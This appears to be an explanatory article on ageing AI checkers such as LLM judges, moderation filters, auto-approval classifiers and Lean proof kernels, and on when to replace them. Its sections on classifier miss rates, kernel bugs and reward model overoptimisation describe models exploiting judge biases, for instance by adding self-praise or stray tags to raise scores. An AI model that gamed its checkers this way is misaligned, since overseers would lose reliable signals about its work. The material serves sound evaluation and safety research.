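# Old AI models as gatekeepers and checkers: lock-in, outdated oversight and the risks of replacement

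## What an AI checker is and how an organisation comes to depend on it

Organisations use AI models to check work as well as to produce it. A model may screen comments on a website, mark school exam essays, or decide whether another program can delete a file. An AI checker is a model whose verdict determines whether something passes. The checked system is the person, program or AI model whose output has to pass the check.

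Developers release new language models every few months, but an organisation that has built its procedures around a checker may keep it for years. A model from 2024 can therefore end up judging the work of models from 2026. The arguments for keeping the older model and for replacing it both depend on how a checker works and on what the organisation has built up around it.

Checkers take three forms. A filter blocks unwanted material and lets the rest through. A grader gives a score that determines what happens next. An approver must clear an action before it can go ahead. The forms overlap in practice, since a grader with a pass mark works much like a filter.

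### From input to consequence

A hypothetical insurer installed a language model in 2024 to approve the letters that tell customers whether their claims have succeeded. Newer AI systems have since replaced staff as the main writers of the drafts, but the 2024 model must still approve each letter before it goes out.

The model receives the draft letter, the claim file and the customer's policy, with written instructions to compare them and score the letter from 0 to 100 for accuracy and clarity. The insurer set the pass threshold at 80 and decided that letters scoring 80 or more go to the customer and the rest go to a claims handler. Other checkers learn their standard during training, from many examples labelled with the right verdict.

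Such a checker can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a bad output that the checker lets through, such as a letter refusing a claim under a clause that the customer's policy does not contain. A false rejection is a good output that it blocks, such as a correct letter with unusual wording. Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 drafts a month through the model and 200 of them are wrong. If the model passes 10 per cent of the wrong letters, 20 reach customers. If it blocks 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct ones, 294 wait unnecessarily for a handler, and these are more than three in five of all the letters it blocks. A threshold of 90 would let fewer wrong letters through but block more correct ones. No threshold can eliminate both errors unless every correct letter scores above every wrong one.

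### LLM judges and reward models

The insurer's checker is an LLM judge. It uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to score or compare the outputs of other models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common set-up, in which the judge receives a question and two candidate answers and decides which answer is better, sometimes with written reasoning. A judge can also rate one answer on a scale or answer a yes-or-no question about it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a version in which the judge is also given a reference answer for comparison, which helps when the judge may not know the facts.

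The instructions can be very short. A sample in the *Guide* tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, asks it to rate helpfulness, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 10, and specifies the format of the reply. The rest of the standard comes from the model's training, so the same instructions given to a different model make a different checker. Some developers also fine-tune a judge by training an existing model on examples of good verdicts.

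A reward model checks answers earlier, while the model writing them is still in training. It scores the answers, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the new model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Singh and colleagues note that automatic evaluators are now used for this as well as for checking finished answers. A filter's mistake affects one output, but a model can learn a reward model's consistent mistake and keep making it after the reward model is no longer in use.

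### Three checkers in use

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers developers a free filter for harmful content, with its release date in its name. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still presents it as the company's model for identifying such content. The filter is built on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. It returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each of 13 categories, including harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm. OpenAI's developer guide shows the filter checking output from GPT-5.6, a much newer model. The published test results date from the September 2024 release, and OpenAI states that they do not cover more recent datasets or models. This leaves a gap in the public evidence but does not show that the filter fails on newer text. In the same guide,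 OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic decision to block, partly because a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harm it is refusing to help with.

Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated scoring engine to grade written answers in its school examinations, known as STAAR. The engine does the first marking of nearly all answers in English. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the procedure. Educators agree on sample answers that exemplify each mark. The engine is then trained on trial answers that people have scored, and the agency requires its scores to match those of human scorers as often as human scorers match one another. In live use, the engine gives each answer a score and a confidence value, which estimates how likely the score is to match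 a human's. At least a quarter of the answers then go to human scorers, whose marks replace the engine's. These answers include a random sample, those with unusual features and those with low confidence values. A school district can also request a human rescore for a fee, which the agency waives if the mark changes.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports 9.69 million reading and writing responses in one season, of which about 72 per cent kept a score from the automated scoring engine alone. State officials stress that the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT, but Walter Stroup, a former education professor at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle in *Making the Grade* (2026) that it is still machine learning.

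Districts have begun to challenge those marks. Requests to rescore written answers on the reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 a year later and 64,489 in spring 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after the latest reviews. Computers had given 58 per cent of the original marks and people 42 per cent. If the engine's share of all marking was still near its 2024 level, these figures do not show that it marks too low more often than people do. They cannot rule that out either, because districts choose which answers to send back.

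The approver among these examples works inside Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent is a model that writes and runs programs for its user. Claude Code used to ask the user before most risky steps by default, and users approved 97 per cent of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In "auto mode", a second model reviews the actions instead. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August 14, 2026. OpenAI says it has a similar arrangement for its own coding agent, Codex, in which a separate Codex agent grades requests to act outside the sandbox, the closed-off area where the main agent works.

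Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker with two stages. A quick yes-or-no check, set to err towards blocking, looks at each action that simpler rules have not already allowed. Anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons in writing. Both see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade them to allow an action. The quick check alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but missed 17 per cent of the real cases, a figure based on just 52 cases. Blocked harmless actions are false rejections and missed real cases are false acceptances, which Anthropic calls false positives and false negatives.

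To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic later slipped one dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects.

### Which version is doing the checking

Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Users can set another model by its full name, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives Sonnet 4.6 as the example. Setting a model this way creates a pinned version, which is one exact release that stays in use while newer releases appear.

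The alternative is an alias, a general name that the provider can point at a new model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts the alias "gpt-4o" with the fixed release "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" and treats using only an alias as a software defect, because the software's behaviour can change even when its code doesn't. *Silent Updates* (2026) compared nine providers. All offered some kind of versioned name, five documented a release that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of which release each alias currently pointed to. The Chinese company DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving several versions of its model behind it. An organisation that relies on an alias may therefore have its checker replaced without deciding to replace it.

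A pinned model can still give different verdicts on the same question, because language models generate text partly at random. When *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet as judges on the same test questions, one changed about 5 per cent of its verdicts and the other about 15 per cent. A pin also lasts only until the provider's shutdown date, and many developers are not ready for it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that four in five migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown.

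### How dependence builds up

The insurer could have switched to another checker at little cost on the day it installed this one, but two years later it no longer can. If switching becomes so expensive that the insurer keeps the old model even though a better one exists, the insurer is locked in, as can happen with ordinary software.

The threshold is the first thing that ties an organisation to a particular model. Staff at the insurer chose 80 after reading several hundred letters and comparing their own opinions with the model's scores. Another model might give the same letter 71 or 93, and 80 would then be the wrong threshold. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". In Texas, the state agency and the scoring engine's supplier, Cambium Assessment, used 2023 data to decide together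 which features of an answer should bypass or trigger human review. The engine's settings now contain examination policy, such as the rule that an essay of eight words or fewer gets zero without a human reading it. Texas still has a reference point outside the engine, because the supplier rebuilds its scoring models from fresh human marks during the test period, whereas the insurer stopped collecting human marks in 2024.

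The insurer's records now depend on the model too. Each month the board sees the share of letters that pass at the first attempt, and it can compare the months because the same model has produced every figure. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that changing the judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same. The new judge may be more capable or biased in another direction, or the surrounding software may read its replies differently. If the insurer replaced the model and its pass rate rose from 88 to 93 per cent, the board could not tell from that figure whether the letters had improved.

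Other systems also come to depend on the checker's output. OpenAI suggests feeding moderation results into logs, audit trails and queues for human review, and each of these is then set up for scores in a certain form and range. The insurer's scores determine which handler gets a rejected letter and go into an archive kept for the regulator. In Texas, exam scores feed the A-to-F ratings of schools. The Austin Chronicle reported that after the Arlington district had its tests rescored, 38 campuses received higher scores and some moved from an F to a D. The state can take over districts whose ratings stay low, so a small difference in essay marking may affect a whole district.

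Contracts and policies can name a specific checker. The insurer's compliance manual names the exact version of the 2024 model, and an outside firm that supplies the drafting systems earns a fee for each letter that passes first time. A new checker would require a new manual and would change what the firm earns. Budgets also make a checker harder to replace, even if they don't name it. Texas hired roughly 15,000 human scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. An agency spokesman told Menchaca that returning to hand scoring would take four to five times as many scorers as now and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

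People also learn what an AI checker will pass. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle she thought she had used AI to score one of her students' practice essays. Her reason was that "this is who's going to be your evaluator". At the insurer, the engineers who maintain the drafting systems noticed that letters quoting a policy clause in the opening paragraph usually score above 80. They added this to the drafting instructions, and every letter now opens that way. The compliance manual does not mention the practice, and the managers who would decide whether to replace the checker do not know about it.

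## The case for keeping an established checker

Some of the things that tie an organisation to an old checker are valuable, including a consistent standard. Consistency helps both the people who read the results and those whose work has to pass, and switching to a better model can disrupt it.

### Trends need a fixed instrument

A trend in scores means something only if the measuring instrument stays the same. Suppose the insurer's letters averaged 84 in June under the 2024 model. The insurer installs a newer model on July 1, and July's letters average 89. The board sees a five-point improvement. An analyst then runs both months' letters through both models and gets these averages:

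| | June letters | July letters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 84 | 82 | −2 |
| Newer model | 91 | 89 | −2 |

Scoring both months with the same model, whether old or new, shows that the letters got slightly worse. Switching to the newer model hid this decline because it scores the same letters seven points higher.

Nothing else would have warned the board. *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE VERSION SHIFT* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) points out that when an organisation replaces an LLM judge, the instructions and the threshold stay in place and people treat the change as an upgrade. The board also could not have corrected for the swap by assuming that newer judges are stricter, since two of the three upgrades that Zhang and Yang tested made the judge more lenient.

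The analyst settled the matter with one rerun. Comparability is therefore a reason for the insurer to keep the old model available, but not to keep it in charge. Outsiders have only the published figures and cannot rerun anything, whether they are regulators comparing insurers or investors comparing the credit scores behind mortgages from different years. The insurer also loses this ability once the provider shuts the model down.

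### Faults that staff already know

Handlers who have worked beside the 2024 model for two years know some of the mistakes it tends to make. Suppose it passes 20 wrong letters a month, and 15 of them concern claims in a foreign currency. The handlers have noticed this and read every foreign-currency letter themselves, so only five wrong letters reach customers. A newer model is the better checker on its own, passing 12 wrong letters a month, but these are spread evenly over all kinds of claim. If foreign-currency claims make up one letter in 20 and the handlers go on reading only those, they will catch fewer than one of the 12 on average, and more than 11 a month will reach customers until somebody finds out where the new model makes mistakes.

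AI judges do make consistent errors. Zhang and Yang had pairs of older and newer models score research proposals, including some known to be sound and some known to be flawed. Qwen 3.5, the older model in one pair, scored the sound proposals too low, while Gemma 3, the older model in another, scored the flawed ones too high. Staff who knew this would recheck low scores from Qwen and high scores from Gemma, but neither precaution would help much with the other model.

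Long use, however, reveals a checker's wrongful rejections better than its wrongful approvals. A handler reads each letter the insurer's model blocks and can see when the block was a mistake, but a letter wrongly passed goes to a customer, who may not know enough to complain. After two years the insurer may know a lot about the model's false rejections and almost nothing about its false acceptances, which do more harm. Zhang and Yang found the faults of their judges by testing them on proposals of known quality, and an organisation could learn as much about a new model in the same way before installing it. The argument from known faults is therefore strong if an organisation has sampled its checker's approvals over the years, but weak if it has only waited for complaints.

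### A standard that people can learn and appeal against

People need to know what standard their work will have to meet. A Texas pupil who practises essays in the autumn is preparing for marking in the spring, and the practice becomes less useful if the standard changes in between. A stricter checker at the insurer would reduce the drafting firm's fees even if the quality of the firm's work stayed the same.

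Appeals depend on stability too. A school district that challenges a mark must show that it was wrong under the standard in force on the day of the exam. If the scoring engine has changed since, a higher mark on a second run could mean that the first mark was a mistake, or only that the new engine is more generous. A pupil who failed also has a grievance if an equally good essay passed in a different year.

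People can exploit a standard once they have learned it. Every letter from the insurer now opens with a policy clause that does nothing for customers, and keeping the 2024 model preserves that habit along with any honest learning.

The argument also depends on whether the standard exists outside the model. Texas could replace its scoring engine and keep the same standard if it tested the new engine against human marks. The insurer has no recent human marks to test against, so its model's scores are the only working definition of a good letter, and changing the model would change that definition. Accountability gives the insurer a reason to keep the model, but only because the insurer let its human marking lapse.

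Some researchers add an argument from trust: an older, weaker model is less able to mislead the people who rely on it.

### Why a proof checker does not need to be clever

The best case for an old checker comes from mathematics. A formal proof checker is an ordinary program, with no AI in it, that tests whether a proof follows the rules of a precisely defined logic. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of one such system, Lean, at Microsoft in 2013, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. AI companies now use Lean to check proofs that their models write.

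To use Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a statement in Lean's language and then a proof of it. Lean treats the proof as a program and the statement as a specification of what that program must produce. Suppose we have proofs that A implies B and that B implies C, and want to prove that A implies C. In Lean, the first proof is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B, and the second is a function that takes a proof of B and returns a proof of C. The new proof takes a proof of A, applies the first function to it and applies the second function to the result. Lean checks at every step that a function receives what it requires. If the writer gave the proof of A directly to the second function, Lean would reject the whole proof.

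Lean's developers call the part that makes these comparisons the kernel. Everything else in Lean, including the tools that search for proofs and the large shared library Mathlib, produces material for the kernel to check. LambdaClass's *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the kernel would still catch an invalid proof even if all of these other parts contained bugs. Specialists call this separation of the verifier from the prover the de Bruijn criterion.

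The kernel therefore does not need to match the prover's ability. The prover must supply every step of the proof, and the kernel only checks whether each step follows the rules. A model may find an argument that no mathematician would have thought of, but the kernel checks it the same way it checks a student's exercise. An LLM judge, by contrast, has to find the errors in a letter on its own, and it can miss mistakes made by a writer that has more knowledge.

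### AI-written proofs in 2026

AI companies tested this division of labour on a large scale in 2026. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. In November, the mathematician Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

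Some of these proofs are far too long for a human referee. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents took a little under two weeks to write a Lean proof of the theorem, which mathematicians had proved on paper in the 1990s. The code runs to 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at it, his computer ran out of memory, and he could check the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A proof checker can check a stronger prover's work without becoming more intelligent, but it may need much better hardware.

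The method also works on software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, but cover only the inputs tried. The team turned these tests into formal statements about every input up to 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote proofs that the programs would not crash on any of them. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude wrote them for Rocq, a proof system that, like Lean, relies on a kernel. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

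In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. Google DeepMind made Lean's kernel an explicit gatekeeper in this system, which accepts a proof only if the kernel checks it against an approved specification.

### Mistakes in the kernel

A kernel is still software, and it can contain bugs that a clever prover might exploit. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with AI help. The proof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the failure to a missing check in the program and finds no flaw in the underlying logic. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

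Careful users also run proofs through a second, independent checker. The best known, nanoda, had a different bug, and a week-old copy of it also accepted the false proof. Its developer had already fixed that bug, so a current copy would have caught the error. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works but users need up-to-date versions of both programs. A user who never updated the kernel would keep its known bugs.

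Paulson (2026), who works on the rival system Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's kernel contains too much. Isabelle's code for complicated kinds of definition sits outside its kernel and builds them from a few basic rules, so a mistake in that code cannot make the system accept a contradiction. Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Some contrary evidence came within days, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so Paulson's remark may still hold for false proofs that somebody has put forward as real.

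For many years Lean's users found very few serious bugs of this kind. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) attributes the spike in 2026 to AI models that had become good at finding them. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to. In response to the spike, he supervised Claude as it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that the kernel's design cannot accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it does not cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the Riemann proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them.

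Lean's users can therefore repair or replace their checker without changing what counts as a valid proof. Two kernels for the same logic should agree on every proof that both finish checking, so if they disagree, at least one has a bug. But when two LLM judges disagree about a letter, both may be working as their developers intended. Lean took time to become this stable. A proof written for one early version could fail in the next, and users had to keep repairing their libraries.

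### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot verify that the statement is the one its users wanted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states this limit explicitly and advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious.

Xena gives an example of a mistranslated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A hasty translation into Lean might let a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the translated statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This error does no great harm, because the kernel would reject any attempt to prove the statement. A translation that is true but easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a correct proof of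 it.

Readers can also misunderstand what a Lean file covers. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Someone who saw the paper and the successful check could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

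People can reduce this risk by reading the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof. The Signal proofs contain about 6.5 million lines but rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, so reviewers have to trust about one line in 250. Even these shorter parts can be hard to check. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Checking the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easier for Anthropic because Mathlib already contained a version that human experts had checked, and a program confirmed that Anthropic's statement matched it.

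The proofs about the 123 libraries are limited in a similar way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, and that they apply to a model of the processor and the operating system. They show that the program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but a library could meet that standard and still return a wrong answer.

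### From proofs to judgements of quality

Most AI checkers judge things for which nobody has written a complete specification. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, separates what a specification describes, what a program does and what happens in the world, and treats the gaps between them as a serious difficulty for all formal methods. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, goes further and argues that even physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules. Rules for judging whether a letter is clear to a worried customer are no easier to write.

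Parts of the insurer's task do allow a formal check. An ordinary program can test whether the clause cited in a letter exists in the customer's policy and whether the sum matches the claim file. It would catch a letter that refuses a claim under a clause that is not in the policy, however fluent the letter is. The program needs an update when the policies change, but not when a better model starts writing the letters. The age of the insurer's judge therefore matters less as more of the work moves into checks of this kind.

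Other questions remain matters of judgement, such as whether a clause about gradual damage applies to a pipe that leaked for a week and then burst. For these questions, the insurer can still cite comparability, known faults and a stable standard as reasons to keep the 2024 model, but not the example of Lean, because the model has to recognise bad arguments.

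## The case for replacing checkers as the systems they check improve

The insurer's threshold dates from 2024, and the newer systems that now draft its letters make different mistakes. The first argument for replacing a checker is that the work it checks can change while the checker stays the same.

### The same checker with better letters

In a new example with round figures, the insurer's 2024 model passes 95 per cent of good letters and blocks 90 per cent of bad ones, and at first 30 per cent of the drafts are bad. Out of 1,000 drafts, the model passes 665 of the 700 good ones and blocks 35. It blocks 270 of the 300 bad ones and passes 30. So 35 of its 305 rejections are mistakes, or about 11 per cent, and 30 of the 695 letters it accepts are bad, or about 4 per cent.

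The insurer then buys a newer drafting system that gets 10 per cent of its letters wrong. The second row of the table shows what happens if the checker still catches 90 per cent of the bad letters. The third row shows what happens if the new system no longer makes crude errors, such as citing a clause that doesn't exist, and the checker misses half of the subtler errors that remain.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Good, blocked | Bad, blocked | Mistaken share of rejections | Good, passed | Bad, passed | Bad share of accepted letters |
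|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drafter, 300 bad | 35 | 270 | 11.5% | 665 | 30 | 4.3% |
| New drafter, 100 bad, same detection | 45 | 90 | 33.3% | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| New drafter, 100 bad, half missed | 45 | 50 | 47.4% | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |

In the second row, customers are much better off, but a third of the rejections are now mistakes. The checker hasn't changed, but it has fewer bad letters to catch, so the good letters it blocks make up a larger share of those that reach the handlers. In the third row, customers are worse off than at the start, even though the new system writes a third as many bad letters as the old one.

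These two effects support replacement to different degrees. The rise in mistaken rejections would affect any checker with the same error rates, however new. To bring the mistaken share back to 11 per cent while still catching 90 bad letters, a new checker could block only about 12 of the 900 good ones, or 1.3 per cent instead of 5. The insurer would need a more accurate model, and a newer one might not be accurate enough.

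The rise in bad letters reaching customers depends on how many subtle faults the checker misses. It would have to miss about 39 per cent of these faults before the share of bad letters sent returned to its old level. Even a checker that misses half of them is worth having, because without one 10 per cent of the letters sent would be bad.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes LLM judges by the same kinds of error rate and allows the rates to differ between kinds of output. A single accuracy figure from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on today's letters. Experiments are needed to show whether older judges miss more of newer models' mistakes, and Singh and colleagues study this question under the name "future-proofing".

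### When a system learns from its checker

The arithmetic leaves out the checker's effect on the letters. People adjust their work to whatever passes, as the insurer's engineers did with their opening policy clauses. Training against a reward model makes the same kind of adjustment automatically and far more thoroughly. Economists and AI researchers call this danger Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

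Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

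They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model itself. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

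R is the gain in true quality over the original model, and d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's output. d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the optimised model divided by its probability under the original. The coefficient α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults cancel the gain.

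With the made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a peak gain of 1 at d = 2. The gain falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4, where the model is no better than before optimisation. These distances correspond to picking the best of about 150, 22,000 and 24 million answers. Selection alone therefore has to be extreme to do much harm, but reinforcement learning usually moves a model much further.

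Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. These results support replacing a weak scorer with a stronger one.

Another of their results counts against the simplest version of the argument. When they optimised a model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same, so the larger model did not exploit the scorer more. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose, so the formulas may fail for models that can.

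### What refreshing the scorer achieves

The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of what regular replacement is worth. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh human judgements before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Multiplying by k gives the total:

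R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the scorer therefore adds βd log k to the final quality. Each extra round adds less than the one before, with the second adding about 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with four rounds of training. In each round they collected new judgements of the latest model's answers and trained a new reward model. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four with every method. The best results came from training each new reward model on data from all the rounds, not just the latest. Their models were small, and the judgements again came from a larger reward model rather than people. If the finding holds more widely, an organisation that replaces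 its checker should keep the old cases and add new ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Extra data brings slow progress because the gain depends on the logarithm of M. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do damage.

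They proved this for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve, then tested how the peak gain depends on M. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the judgements, and much smaller proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 of them. The predicted curve fitted the results closely, but for the smallest proxies the tests could not distinguish it from growth in proportion to log M, without the square root. If the formula holds, 500 times as much data raises the peak gain by only about 40 per cent.

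For the insurer, this means that a fixed checker can withstand only so much optimisation pressure, and how much does not depend on its release date. A 2024 model may remain sound for years if nobody optimises against it, while a new one trained on little data may fail within a single training run.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences. LLM judges are vulnerable too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise, and trained a model against it. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the judge's score kept rising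 while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned the rewarded behavior, perhaps because it rarely occurred in that kind of answer.

A developer who controls a model's training can sometimes protect an old judge instead of replacing it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small judge marked answers to school mathematics problems. The judge was given the correct answers, yet the model in training soon learned to raise its marks with stray brackets and web-page tags. The researchers then changed the training method to favour solutions whose score did not depend on small details. With this change, a weaker judge gave the same result as a stronger judge without it. The insurer probably can't use this approach, because it buys its drafting systems from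 an outside firm.

### Correcting an old judge instead of replacing it

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an organisation that keeps a judge with known biases cannot work out how to correct for them from the judge's verdicts alone. If a judge comparing pairs of letters often prefers the more elaborate one, elaborate letters may be better, or the judge may be biased towards them. In the usual statistical model, adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate letter and subtracting the same amount from the judge's bias leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Both explanations therefore fit the verdicts equally well, however many comparisons the judge makes.

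The insurer can settle the question by having a person mark some letters, or by showing the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. Xu and colleagues also tested fifteen judges and found the bias strong in several cheap models and absent in the leading ones. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, always chose the more elaborate one. This favours replacing a weak judge with a strong one, although the difference follows capability rather than age, since some of the biased judges were fairly recent.

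Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when people correct a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Their set-up resembles the insurer's. Every output is either good or bad, and the judge gives each one a yes or a no. Three numbers describe the situation:

- b is the share of the model's outputs that are good.
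- p is the share of good outputs that the judge passes.
- q is the share of bad outputs that the judge blocks.

The judge's agreement with the truth is bp + (1 − b)q. The aim is to estimate b from a small random sample with human labels and a much larger set of judge verdicts. One good method averages the judge's verdicts, then corrects that average by the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on the labelled sample. The correction removes the judge's bias, but the small sample limits its precision.

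The first of the proof's two parts uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. It shows that no unbiased method can beat a well-tuned version of the one just described, and that the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If ρ² is 0.5, the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

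The second part assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. It then maximizes ρ² over b, p and q. For any given agreement and model score, ρ² is highest when the judge blocks either none of the bad outputs or all of them. ρ² is at most 1/9 if the judge blocks none. If it blocks all of them, ρ² approaches but never exceeds 0.5, and it gets close only when the judge and model are equally accurate and both nearly perfect.

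Even this best case is limited. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 answers right and its judge also makes ten mistakes, the judge does best by catching all ten wrong answers and wrongly rejecting ten right ones. Half of its 20 rejections are then false, which gives a ρ² of about 0.495 and makes each human label worth just under two. High agreement with the truth is the figure that developers most often quote for a judge. It guarantees very little, because a judge that approved every answer would also agree 99 per cent of the time, and its verdicts would be worthless.

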